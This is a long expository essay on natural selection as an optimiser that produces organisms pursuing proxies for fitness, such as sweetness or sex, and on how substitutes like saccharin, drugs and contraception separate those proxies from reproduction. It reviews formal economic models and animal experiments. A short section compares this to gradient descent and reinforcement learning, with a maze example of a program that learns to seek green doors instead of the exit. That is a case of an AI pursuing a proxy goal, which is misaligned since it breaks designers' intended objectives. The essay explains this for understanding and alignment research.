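# Evolution as an optimiser: why organisms pursue proxies for fitness, and what drugs and contraception do to them

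## Natural selection as an optimiser and organisms as its agents

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common when they help organisms leave more descendants. It has produced organisms that mostly want food, sex, comfort and status, not descendants as such. For most of evolutionary history this difference had little practical effect, because the animals that got food and sex also tended to leave descendants. But an addictive drug can produce a feeling of reward without the achievement that used to bring it, and contraception allows sex without conception.

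Biologists and philosophers often compare natural selection to a creator and organisms to its agents, since selection builds organisms that then act on their own motives. Selection is a creator only metaphorically, because it has no mind, but organisms are agents almost literally, as when a chimpanzee looks for fruit. How far the comparison holds depends on what selection pushes towards and on what it takes for an organism to have a goal.

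### Fitness and inclusive fitness

The *fitness* of an organism or a gene variant is its expected contribution to later generations. This expectation averages over luck, so an animal killed by lightning may still have been fit.

An animal also makes that contribution through its relatives, because they carry copies of the same variants. *Inclusive fitness* therefore counts both the animal's own offspring and its effect on its relatives' reproduction, with the latter weighted by relatedness (r). For full sisters r is one half. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, explains in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, on the site Read the Sequences, that any variation in one sister's genome has a 50% chance of appearing in the other's. Only variation within the species counts, so the large overlap between human and chimpanzee genes does not make them kin in this sense.

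Suppose a rare variant leads a female to help her sister. She gives up one offspring (the cost, c = 1), and her sister raises three more than she otherwise would (the benefit, b = 3). The helper's personal fitness falls by one. The lost offspring would have carried the variant with probability 1/2, so the variant loses half a copy on average. Each extra niece or nephew carries it with probability 1/4 (a 1/2 chance that the sister has it, times a 1/2 chance that she passes it on), so the three together add three quarters of a copy. The variant therefore gains a quarter of a copy on average, and it spreads.

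The biologist W. D. Hamilton's general rule is that helping spreads when rb > c. In this example, 1.5 > 1, but with only two extra offspring the variant would neither spread nor decline. This simple form of the rule assumes that costs and benefits are additive. *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte, 2020) treats that restriction as important.

### An optimiser without intentions

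An *optimiser* here means a process or agent that pushes outcomes towards higher values of some measure, whether or not it has intentions. Natural selection can therefore be an optimiser without having a plan. A critic complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, a perfect machine could come about without a maker who knew how to make it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, accepts this description and regards it as the theory's great insight.

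As Paternotte explains, selection is guaranteed to raise a population's average fitness only if the environment stays fixed. The environment includes the population's genetic make-up, which selection itself keeps changing. Average fitness is therefore a poor candidate for the measure that selection optimises, although a naive reading of a theorem that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930 implies that it always rises under selection.

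The helping example shows how selection can lower average fitness. Now the animals meet unrelated partners in pairs, and helping still lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. In a population of helpers, everyone nets 2. A non-helper among them gains 3 and loses nothing, so non-helping spreads until nobody helps and everyone nets 0. The population ends up worse off than it began, even though selection favoured the variant that did better at every step.

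Selection can also promote variants that lower an individual's own expected number of offspring. In a review of Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes an example from the economist Arthur Robson. One variant makes its bearers choose a gamble that yields 1 or 9 offspring with equal chances, and another makes them choose one that yields 1 or 8. Any individual should prefer the first gamble. Suppose, though, that a single coin toss settles the first gamble for all bearers in a generation, as a harsh winter might, while each bearer of the second variant gets its own toss. The second type then multiplies by a steady 4.5 per generation, while the first multiplies by 9 in good generations and 1 in bad ones. After one good and one bad generation, the first type has grown ninefold and the second about twentyfold.

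Natural selection is an optimiser in a narrow sense. It raises the frequency of variants that out-reproduce their current rivals, but it works without foresight and need not benefit the population or even the individual carrying the variant. It can fairly be called a creator if "creator" means the source of the design, not someone who had the design in mind.

### When an organism counts as an agent

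In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) rejects the idea that evolution itself has a goal, but sees this as compatible with goal-directed behaviour in the organisms it produces. His 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, makes the same distinction. According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha considers talk of agents well grounded when biologists apply it to evolved organisms, but prone to overreach and confusion when they apply it to selection.

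According to Okasha, three kinds of biological fact can justify describing organisms as agents: behaviour that homes in on an end point, flexibility in response to circumstances, and the possession of adaptations (traits that evolved because they confer a fitness advantage). He adds the precondition that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness or perhaps its inclusive fitness, which he calls *unity of purpose*.

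An organism's traits have usually evolved because they benefit the organism, but there are exceptions. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that kill sperm bearing the Y. These males produce far fewer viable sperm than normal. The trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome, even though it harms the fly. Okasha also describes ants infected with a liver fluke, which climb to the tip of a blade of grass every evening and clamp themselves there, where a sheep is likely to eat them. This behaviour helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, so it can't be explained by any goal of the ant's.

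Wilson asks how strict the condition is. If a single trait that evolved for some other reason destroys unity, hardly any organism qualifies, because conflict among genes is common. If unity comes in degrees, there is no clear point at which to stop treating something as an agent. The second reading seems right, and its vagueness is tolerable, because human agency also comes in degrees and we still explain people by their goals when some of those goals clash.

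Birch worries instead that the condition admits too much. The parts of a watch all serve one purpose, yet nobody treats a watch as an agent. He suggests that adaptedness together with flexible behaviour justifies treating something as an agent. An animal that can do several things in a given situation faces something like a choice, and fitness provides a standard for judging that choice. A gene faces no such choice. When biologists speak of a gene "choosing" how to promote its own replication, they are using a simpler picture to describe a change in frequencies across a population. Birch finds the picture useful, but more fictional than saying the same of an ant.

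The biologist Gardner (2019) thinks that this discussion puts description ahead of prediction. He considers the agent concept worthwhile if it helps biologists form testable hypotheses. That is a reasonable demand, and Paternotte, building on work by Okasha and Johannes Martens, shows that one way to meet it is to compare the behaviour that selection would spread with the behaviour that a rational agent would choose. The table shows this comparison for the two sisters from earlier, now with each able to help the other.

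| What the animal counts | Its own action | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fitness | Helps | 2 | −1 |
| Personal fitness | Does not help | 3 | 0 |
| Inclusive fitness (r = 1/2) | Helps | 3 | 0.5 |
| Inclusive fitness (r = 1/2) | Does not help | 2.5 | 0 |

An agent that cared only about personal fitness would never help, whatever its partner did, while one that cared about inclusive fitness would always help. Hamilton's rule predicts that helping spreads among sisters at these values, so here selection produces animals that behave as if they were maximising inclusive fitness.

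The match is fragile, though. If both animals receive an extra bonus when both help, costs and benefits no longer simply add up, and inclusive fitness calculated this way stops giving the right answer. A different quantity, from the biologist Alan Grafen, restores the match for every game with two players and two options. Paternotte then offers a game with three options in which he finds that Grafen's quantity fails as well. "Organisms act as if they maximised X" is therefore something to establish for one kind of interaction at a time. (Which measure of fitness is the right one for humans is a further dispute.)

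Even a perfect match concerns only the evolutionary function of behaviour, not what goes on in the animal's head. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say that they "want" the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha points out that the bee has no such desire and is responding to its hormones. He also discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the day in response to light, although the benefit probably comes from something that goes with light, such as avoiding predators. An experimenter could therefore use a lamp to move the plankton with no benefit to them.

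### Programmers, robots and rebellion

The best-known version of the creator-and-agent comparison is in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which called organisms survival machines for their genes. In a talk published in Edge's *The Selfish Gene: Thirty Years On*, Dennett recalled being struck by that line on the book's first page.

Dawkins argued that genes cannot steer behaviour as it happens, because they act by directing the manufacture of proteins, which is slow, while an animal has to react in fractions of a second. He compared them to a programmer who has to give a chess program all its instructions before it plays. One compact instruction is a list of rewards, such as a sweet taste or orgasm, together with a capacity to learn whatever brings them. Dawkins noted that such a list amounts to a prediction about the environment, and that this prediction does not account for saccharin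 or unnaturally plentiful sugar. He also described using contraception as a small rebellion against the genes.

In Dennett's thought experiment, the creator is a person who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by spending the time until then in a freezer. The person builds a robot to carry and protect the freezer, find energy and avoid danger. Because the sleeper cannot advise it, the robot must be able to assess situations its builder never thought of and form its own plans. The better it is at this, the less the builder can be sure that its plans will keep serving the builder's interests. Dennett compared humans' relation to their genes with the robot's relation to the sleeper. In *Postscript, 1994*, he wrote that he was surprised that many philosophers had dismissed or ignored this suggestion as too radical, since the biology behind it was not even controversial.

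In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that if what is good for people can differ from what helps their genes spread, they have reason to examine their evolved impulses and override those that benefit the genes at their own expense. He was writing about human rationality, so he treated this difference as an opportunity. A designer who had built an agent to serve the designer's own goals would see it as a problem.

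All three versions are imperfect analogies. The programmer and the sleeper know what they want and could in principle be disappointed, but selection cannot, and "the interests of the genes" is shorthand for which variants would become more common. The versions still share a structure with natural selection, in which a process shaped the agent by one measure and the agent now acts on something else.

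### Carrying out adaptations

Organisms carry out the responses that worked for their ancestors. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides therefore called them adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers. In the 1970s some biologists summed up the new evolutionary study of social behaviour by saying that people strive to spread their genes. The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing in *Discover* in 1997, called this theory "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong". People use contraception, adopt unrelated children, take vows of celibacy and go without food to buy heroin. Pinker credited Tooby, Cosmides and the anthropologist Donald Symons with seeing that gene-centred evolution never predicted that people would strive to spread their genes.

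Pinker gives two reasons why organisms pursue proxies for fitness rather than fitness itself. First, genes cannot sense the world or move muscles, so all they can do is help build a brain with its own goals, which concern health, lovers, children and friends. Second, selection is slow. Pinker estimates that people lived as foragers in small nomadic bands for 99% of human existence, and their brains are suited to that life. He illustrates the first reason with birds that mate outside the pair. These birds don't know where babies come from. They seek sex, as human adulterers do, and in birds offspring follow. Pinker was responding to a reviewer who had written that such birds aim to make babies, while human adulterers try to avoid them.

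In a familiar environment, an animal can be said to maximise its fitness by executing adaptations, as well as its information allows, just as a chess program plays to win by executing instructions. But the two descriptions, maximising fitness and executing adaptations, predict different behaviour when something changes and the organism knows about the change. A woman who takes a contraceptive pill knows what it does, and if she were pursuing descendants, that knowledge would discourage her from taking it. Pinker's list is a set of examples and not a measurement, and some items are weaker evidence than they look (contraception can also serve to space births). Still, a few well-informed people who knowingly choose to have no children are enough to show that those people are not pursuing fitness.

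Yudkowsky grants that a creature could in principle want inclusive fitness and work out the rest. It would eat because it knew that starving animals do not reproduce, and it would not need hunger. He gives historical reasons why selection did not produce one. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and an agent that pursued it without detailed knowledge of what causes reproductive success would do badly. Animals were also learning from rewards long before any brain could reason about such things. An animal that eats fat in autumn is rewarded within seconds, but the offspring that the fat makes possible arrive the following summer. When human ancestors became able to plan, the easiest modification was to let them plan for the rewards they already had, because selection works by small changes to what exists and could not replace the whole system at once. This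 argument rests on plausibility rather than experiments, though economists have since turned similar reasoning into formal models.

### The taste for sugar

Sugar is the standard example. Fitness is the *underlying goal*, the measure by which selection shaped the sense of taste. Sweetness is a *proxy*, something an agent wants or responds to that used to go together with the underlying goal. Pinker notes that when food shortages were a constant risk, people could never get too much sweet or fatty food. A liking for sweetness led them to calorie-rich ripe fruit.

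A *substitute* satisfies the proxy without advancing the underlying goal. Saccharin is a pure substitute because it tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Table sugar is only partly a substitute because it does supply energy, though a well-fed person has little use for it.

*Mismatch* is a loss of fitness that arises because the environment has changed faster than the evolved trait. Popular accounts often claim it too quickly. Sugar that ruins somebody's health at sixty, after their children have grown up, may reduce their fitness very little. Demonstrating a mismatch requires counting descendants. It is not enough to show that something harms people's health, or that they enjoy something selection did not shape them to enjoy. The same caution applies to drugs and contraception.

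### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Two methods for training AI systems are similar enough to natural selection to be worth comparing with it. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. *Gradient descent* adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, called the loss, which the designers choose. The algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

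For a single weight w with a loss of (w − 3)², the loss at w = 0 is 9 and the slope is −6, so increasing w reduces the loss. A step of one tenth of the slope takes w to 0.6 and the loss to 5.76. The next step takes w to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3. The same process adjusts billions of weights at once in large networks.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm changes the system so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. Modern systems usually make these changes by gradient descent. A program in a maze might receive 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. The program need not end up representing "reward" or "exit" as its aim. If the exit was always next to a green door during training, a program that heads for green doors scores as well in training as one that heads for the exit.

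Selection works differently from both. It does not compute slopes, and it changes the frequencies of gene variants over generations, while an animal's brain learns from rewards within a single life. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have still taken up the comparison, and their Alignment Forum has a summary of Okasha's later work, *Concepts of agency in biology*.

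## Formal models of why selection builds in proxies

If selection depends only on descendants, why do people value food and sex for their own sake? Economists usually describe a rational agent by its *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent wants more. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show that an agent that fully understood how the world works would leave more descendants if its utility were only its number of descendants than if it also valued eating and sex.

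No animal meets that condition. Three models by economists drop it in different ways, and in each, a taste for food or sex makes up for something the agent doesn't know or can't learn in time.

### Learning in unfamiliar conditions

Arthur Robson, who devised the two gambles with offspring described earlier, addressed the question in a 2001 paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* In his model, as Samuelson and Swinkels summarise it, agents have to learn from experience which foods are most useful where they live. An agent that valued only descendants would have to judge each food by the children it had afterwards, and it would have too few children in one lifetime to learn much that way. Rewarding intermediate goals, such as eating certain nutrients, reduces the problem.

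Hunger can be much easier to learn from than reproductive success, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one food gives a person a 20% chance of a surviving child each year, and a better food gives a 24% chance. The person would need about 850 years on each food before the difference reached two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck, so someone who cared only about children could never learn which food was better. Now suppose that the better food also keeps hunger away for five hours on average instead of four, with a standard deviation of one hour for each food. Eight meals of each are enough to reach the same threshold, so a person who dislikes hunger can learn to prefer the better food within a week.

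Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe Robson's idea as a partial decentralisation of control, which lets an agent respond flexibly to novelty. But the agent is flexible only about new means to an old reward. It soon learns that an unfamiliar fruit relieves hunger, and it would learn just as fast that a substitute does. It would be slow to notice that the substitute brought no children, because it would again have too few births to learn from.

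People also learn little from experience about a danger that gives no clear sign before it kills them. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why most people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms. In their illustration, crossing a snake-infested swamp kills one time in 1,000 and otherwise gives no sign of danger. Eating a poisonous mushroom kills two times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater ill. The mushroom is deadlier per exposure, but 998 eaters in 1,000 survive and know to stop. Someone who keeps crossing the swamp gets no warning, and after about 700 crossings has an even chance of being dead. A fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms.

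### An agent with imperfect beliefs

In Samuelson and Swinkels's main model, which leaves out learning, an agent decides once whether to accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Accepting leads to success with probability p and rejecting with probability q, where success means something like surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent can't observe either probability, but it receives a noisy signal about each, such as how plentiful game seems to be, and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates.

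The crucial assumption is the shared rule, which stands for the difficulty of giving a brain the right way to interpret every kind of evidence. For example, a few years without the usual herds are good evidence about next year's hunting, but many years without a famine are weak evidence that no famine is coming.

Let Δ = p − q be the true effect of accepting on the chance of success, and let δ be the agent's estimate of that effect. Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. The act of accepting has a utility of its own, y, whatever follows from it. The agent accepts if

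y + δ > 0

Selection favours the value of y that produces the most successes. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this value satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

where E[Δ | δ = −y] means the average true effect in the cases where the agent's estimate is exactly −y. In those cases the agent is undecided. If accepting still raised the chance of success on average there, a slightly higher y would tip some undecided agents into accepting and so add successes. If accepting lowered it, a slightly lower y would do better. The best y is zero only if the true effect averages zero whenever the agent thinks that the two choices are equally good. An agent that reads its signals correctly meets this condition, so it needs no taste for the act itself, but agents that misread them will almost always do better with one.

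Suppose that when the agent's estimate is δ, the true effect averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. The best y, the built-in push towards accepting, is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If y were zero, an agent with an estimate of −0.1 would wrongly refuse an option that would help by 0.05 on average. The same agent overestimates the option when its estimate is high, since at δ = 0.6 the true effect averages only 0.4. So selection can favour a push towards eating even in agents that usually overrate food, because y changes only close decisions. If the agent's estimate carried almost no information, the 0.5 in the formula would shrink towards zero and y would become large enough to override nearly any belief. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can't choose to stop for more than a few seconds.

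The strength of an urge therefore depends on how badly the agent would judge close cases without it, so it doesn't measure how much the act contributed to fitness. An agent that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship, however important courtship is. Samuelson and Swinkels infer from people's enjoyment of sex that people are better at working out how to get it than at calculating its benefits.

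They argue that selection shaped the agent's tastes instead of improving its beliefs partly because mutation can change tastes more easily. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever taste leads to more healthy children, however complicated the causal route. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take far more trial and error. They note that a fairly complete description of basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would run to thousands and would probably guide eating less well than taste does.

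They also show that a better rule for interpreting signals would not remove the need for tastes. In one example, the agent observes p perfectly, but its signal about q is pure noise between 0 and 1, and the true q is always 1/3. If the agent takes its signals at face value, the best y is 1/3. A cleverer rule could make the best y zero at that value of q but at no other, so an agent that meets many kinds of situation would still need some tastes.

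The argument convincingly explains how proxies could have evolved, but it doesn't establish that any particular human desire evolved this way. Samuelson and Swinkels don't estimate any actual y, and they support the model mostly with everyday observation. They also assume that an agent's success doesn't depend on how common its type is, an assumption that doesn't hold in the helping games described earlier.

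### The rule applied to contraception

Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. They argue that selection could adjust the intensity of sexual urges much more easily than it could create an agent that knew this figure. Their rule shows what such an urge would have to do. All numbers in the following example are hypothetical except the 2%.

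An encounter has a cost in time or danger, which varies and which the agent judges correctly. All quantities are in percentage points of the chance of a birth, so a cost of 0.5 means that the encounter lowers the chance of a birth at some other time by half a point. The agent believes that an encounter leads to a birth only 0.1% of the time. The true effect is 2 minus the cost, and the agent's estimate is 0.1 minus the cost. The estimate is always 1.9 points too low, so the best y is 1.9. (This simplifies the original model, in which the agent's errors come from its shared rule for reading signals.)

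| Encounter | True effect (Δ) | Agent's estimate (δ) | y + δ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 0.5, no contraception | +1.5 | −0.4 | +1.5 | Mates |
| Cost 3, no contraception | −1.0 | −2.9 | −1.0 | Refuses |
| Cost 0.5, contraception, agent unaware of it | −0.5 | −0.4 | +1.5 | Mates |
| Cost 0.5, contraception, agent aware of it | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.4 | Mates |

Without contraception, the agent makes the right choice every time, although its belief is wrong by a factor of twenty. Contraception reduces the chance of a birth to zero but leaves y at 1.9, so the agent goes on mating. Telling it about the contraception has little effect, because its belief about births did not drive its choices.

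A second agent knows the 2% figure and has a y of zero. In a world without contraception, it accepts and refuses exactly the same encounters as the first agent, so selection there could not have favoured either agent on the basis of these choices. With contraception, the second agent would lose 0.5 and gain nothing, so it refuses.

Better knowledge can also reduce births without any contraception. If the first agent learns the true figure and keeps its y of 1.9, it will accept encounters in which it loses up to 3.9 points, although any loss above 2 lowers its number of births.

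The example explains why contraception does not put people off sex, but not why they choose to use it. A birth still has positive utility in this model, so an agent offered the same encounter with and without contraception would prefer the one without. To want contraception, the agent must value something a child would reduce, such as rest, money or status, more than it values the birth. The model could include such tastes, but they do not follow from the rule for a single option.

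### Inner conflict as useful design

People often struggle against their own appetites. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that some of this inner conflict is useful design, so a struggle doesn't always mean that the appetite no longer suits the environment.

A person's liking for steak affects both whether they eat a steak that is in front of them and whether they go hunting for one. Their beliefs about hunting are fairly reliable because they can observe the herds and the dangers, but their belief that they can safely skip a meal is less reliable because famine can follow many good years. A strong liking would make them go on hunts that they rightly think are too dangerous, while a weak one would lead them to pass up food that they turn out to need.

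The solution is to make it unpleasant to refuse a steak that is in plain view. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the best incentive to accept an option is 1/8 when the option is out of sight and 3/8 when it is in sight. A utility of 1/8 for accepting and a penalty of 1/4 for refusing a visible option produce both values. Because of this penalty, a person who is certain to refuse the steak will still be happier if nobody puts it on the table, and may go to some trouble to avoid the restaurant. Samuelson and Swinkels add that many people move cashews from the coffee table to the pantry for the same reason.

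In the model, this conflict arises in the environment to which selection has fitted the agent, and it improves the agent's decisions there, so it can't be mismatch. Samuelson and Swinkels accept that mismatch also exists. Their example is the urge to put on twenty pounds of fat before winter, advice that people should now resist. But a dieter's struggle with temptation could come from either mismatch or the mechanism in the model, so a claim of mismatch needs evidence about fitness, as it does with sugar.

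### A principal that sets preferences

In a *principal-agent model*, one party sets the incentives or preferences of another, which acts on its own information. In the usual economic version, an employer sets the pay of a worker whose preferences are already fixed. Rayo and Robson, in a draft they marked as preliminary, model nature as a principal that chooses the agent's preferences. They present this as a metaphor for the long-run outcome of selection, in which the individuals whose utility functions best promote their fitness come to dominate the population.

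The individual chooses an action, x, and the best action depends on a state of the world that nobody observes directly. Two sources of information bear on it. One, s, covers whatever stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the fact that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The other, t, is local information that only the living individual can get, such as where the prey is and how strong it looks. The individual never learns s. Rayo and Robson prove that a utility function of the following form still leads the individual to the choice that somebody who knew both s and t would make:

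U = offspring + α(x, s)

The added term, α, depends only on the action and the evolutionary information. The proof requires some regularity conditions, for instance that a higher state of the world always makes more of the action worthwhile and that fitness has a single peak as the action increases.

Their simplest case can be turned into an example about storing fat before winter. Suppose that fitness falls with the square of the distance between the amount stored and the best amount. Evolutionary history points to 10 units and the individual's own observations point to 4. History deserves a weight, λ, of 0.75, because it is the more precise source. (These numbers are again invented.) The best choice is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. In Rayo and Robson's formula the added term is

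α = −(λ/(1 − λ)) × (x − s)²

which here is −3(x − 10)². The individual expects to lose (x − 4)² in fitness by storing x units, and it also dislikes departing from 10, three times as strongly. Balancing the two, it stores 8.5 units without knowing why 10 should matter. An individual that wanted only offspring would have stored 4.

If secure food supplies now make 4 the right amount, the individual still stores 8.5 and loses 4.5² = 20.25 units of fitness, while the individual that wanted only offspring loses nothing. The error grows with λ. The more reliable the evolutionary information was, the more weight it has in the preference, and the more fitness the individual loses once that information is out of date.

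Rayo and Robson illustrate the role of λ with a hike across Baffin Island. Rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers cross so many, yet hikers worry more about polar bears. A strong built-in fear of polar bears serves hikers well because they rarely have a good reason to approach one, but they often have good reasons to cross a river, so their own judgement should count for more there. The anecdote is consistent with the model but doesn't test it.

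They apply the same reasoning to status. When two people face the same conditions, each one's choice reveals something about what that person has observed. The best utility function for the second person therefore includes a pull towards doing more when the first person does more, which economists call keeping up with the Joneses. They connect this with experiments in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey, but were much harder to teach to fear flowers that way. In their model, people copy each other more where the evolutionary information is more precise.

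Rayo and Robson consider two other designs that would have worked equally well for hunter-gatherers. An individual could be born knowing s and want only offspring, or could be an automaton with a fixed response to every possible local signal. They reject both as unrealistic. Nobody is born knowing how well their immune system matches a potential mate's, for example, although people seem to find the smell of compatible mates pleasant. But all three designs lead to the same choices in ancestral conditions, so selection would not have favoured replacing one already in place. Rayo and Robson suggest that the human design may be an accident of evolutionary history.

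The accident matters once conditions change. Rayo and Robson infer that people will sacrifice offspring for other goods, and they consider the fall in fertility as incomes rose to be, at first sight, striking evidence of this. They also acknowledge that the mechanism may no longer be optimal after changes such as the arrival of contraception.

In Rayo and Robson's model, the built-in taste fully makes up for the agent's poor beliefs until the environment changes, whereas in Samuelson and Swinkels's it does so only partly, and the agent makes some mistakes even in ancestral conditions. Neither model settles which version is closer to the truth, and the answer affects how much of people's apparently irrational behaviour has to be explained by modern conditions.

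### Motives tied to survival and birth rates

None of these models shows which proxies an individual should have. Fitness plays out too slowly to guide behaviour, but birth and survival rates at each age play out within a lifetime and change with what a person does. In a principal-agent model, individuals can therefore have motives that track these rates, and so track fitness indirectly.

Individuals in such a model behave as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are, because population growth multiplies across generations, as in Robson's gambles. A family line that triples in each of three generations and then falls to zero has an average multiplier of 2.25 but no living descendants. The resulting caution resembles the probability weighting in cumulative prospect theory, a leading description of how people actually choose between gambles. People in the model are also very averse to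 risk when they have almost nothing, which is consistent with research on the risk preferences of the poor. This is another case in which behaviour that looks irrational may have served fitness, though such a general resemblance is weak support for any one model.

### Proxy failure

In the models so far, selection fits a proxy to its environment and then leaves it alone. John, Caldwell and colleagues argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024) that using a proxy tends to make it worse. Their opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials tried to reduce the number of rats by paying residents a cent for each tail. People cut off tails and let the rats go, and some began to breed rats. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their rats and the population surged.

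John and colleagues describe a *regulator* that has a goal and rewards or selects *agents* by a proxy for it. Neither has to be conscious. Regulators need proxies because they can't observe most complex goals directly or predict every consequence of an action, and because they need a single scale on which to compare options. Pressure towards *proxy failure*, meaning any divergence of the proxy from the goal, arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do little for the goal. Agents that search for more of the proxy, or that merely vary at random and undergo selection by it, will sooner or later find those ways, which often take fewer resources than serving the goal.

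In some birds and fish, female preference for an imperfect proxy has made the proxy less reliable. Many females prefer males with red or yellow colouring, which can indicate good condition when it comes from carotenoid pigments. Some male fish have evolved the ability to make other pigments, possibly using fewer resources, and some male birds have feathers whose structure makes the same amount of pigment look brighter.

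John and colleagues claim only that there is a pressure towards failure, which other forces can resist. A firm that rewards its staff by a bad measure may go bankrupt, and a female that chooses mates by a bad cue may leave fewer surviving offspring. They also describe cues so closely tied to the underlying quality that there is no easier way to produce the cue than to have the quality.

Applying this account to human desires requires distinguishing natural selection from processes that act much faster. In a commentary on the article, the biologist David Haig points out that fitness is not a proxy for anything else. Selection acts on the descendants people leave, so over many generations it should correct a taste that lowers fitness. The faster processes push the other way. A brain that learns from rewards will repeat whatever produces them (John and colleagues apply this to dopamine and addictive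 drugs), and a firm that sells sweetness has no need to sell nutrition. By seeking out sweetness, people help to create an environment in which it no longer indicates food value.

In another commentary, the biologist Keith Harris also emphasises relative speed. He argues that the reliability of a signal between animals depends partly on whether its observers change their preferences faster than the signallers exaggerate it. If that reasoning applies to human appetites, it is discouraging, because selection changes tastes over generations while manufacturers can change a recipe within a year.

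Whether a proxy has failed depends on whose goal is considered. John and colleagues discuss aspartame, which is about 200 times as sweet as sugar. The taste for sweetness fails here as a proxy for calories, as it does with saccharin, but dieters buy aspartame precisely because it lacks the calories. John and colleagues call this *proxy appropriation*, in which a proxy's failure at a lower level serves a higher-level goal. Contraception also fits this description, because it serves the goals of the couple who use it even though the proxy fails by the measure of fitness.

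A third commentary, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024), proposes that having many proxies limits the harm. The brain has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and humans add many varied learned goals. Each goal is a different proxy for fitness, and together they approximate it better when balanced than when a person pursues one to excess. It cites addiction as a case of getting stuck on one goal.

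This plausibly explains why most substitutes do limited damage. Somebody who spends all day on one reward will usually get hungry, lonely or tired, and those feelings pull them back to other things that used to matter for fitness. The defence is much weaker against contraception, because a person can eat well, enjoy sex, have friends and gain status without having children. Variety protects fitness only if at least one proxy still requires descendants, or something that reliably leads to them. A strong enough desire for children would meet this condition.

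### How large the divergence will be

All three of the economists' models depend on a stable past. Rayo and Robson define the evolutionary information as whatever remained constant, and Samuelson and Swinkels let selection settle on the best tastes for one fixed range of situations. Robson's learners can cope with new foods, but only while the nutrients they enjoy still lead to children. John and colleagues criticise this general approach, arguing that formal models in economics and ecology often study a system that has already settled down, whereas proxy failure may be best understood while things are still changing. Their own account covers change but is verbal, and they acknowledge that it is unclear what a formal model of it would look like.

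The models therefore explain why proxies and fitness can separate, but they don't predict how far. In the contraception example, if the agent had believed the chance of a birth to be 1.9% instead of 0.1%, the best y would have been only 0.1. Under the same rule, and faced with the same contraceptive and a cost of 0.5, an agent that knew about the contraception would then refuse to mate instead of mating, since 0.1 − 0.5 is negative.

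Nobody has measured what human ancestors believed about the chance of a birth, or how strong their built-in taste for sex (y) was in these units. People go on having sex when they use contraception, which suggests that the taste is strong. But this infers y from the behaviour, so the behaviour can't also count as a successful prediction. The number of descendants lost also depends on how often people use contraception, how much they want children for their own sake, and how quickly selection alters those wants. The models treat these as unknowns and are as consistent with a small effect on fitness as with a very large one.

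## Experiments and field studies on animals that meet substitutes

The economists' models leave open how strongly a real animal responds to a substitute and how much fitness it loses as a result. Experimenters can measure the response by building a substitute. The loss is harder to measure because it requires following the animals and counting their offspring.

### Why crude models work

In spring, a male three-spined stickleback (a small fish) develops a red belly, claims a territory and attacks other males that enter it. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues put models into more than 20 occupied territories to find out what provokes the attack. Tinbergen (1948) reports in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that models with a red belly drew much fiercer attacks than silver ones, and that their exact shape hardly mattered. Courtship depends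 on a different cue, the swollen belly of a female full of eggs. Males courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly and took little notice of a real dead stickleback without one. A male raised alone responded to the models in the same ways before it had seen another stickleback.

Tinbergen called cues like these *sign stimuli*. In a stickleback's normal surroundings, a fish with a red belly is almost always a rival, so the male can recognise rivals by that cue alone. As a result, anything else that is red underneath can also make him respond as he would to a rival.

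None of these models was tested against a live fish, however. A *supernormal stimulus* is an exaggerated or artificial cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, looked for such cues in gull eggs. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he made about 200 fake eggs, took them to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling and watched how the gulls responded. Colour and spots made little difference, but size and shape mattered, and the gulls went to great lengths to retrieve a very large egg.

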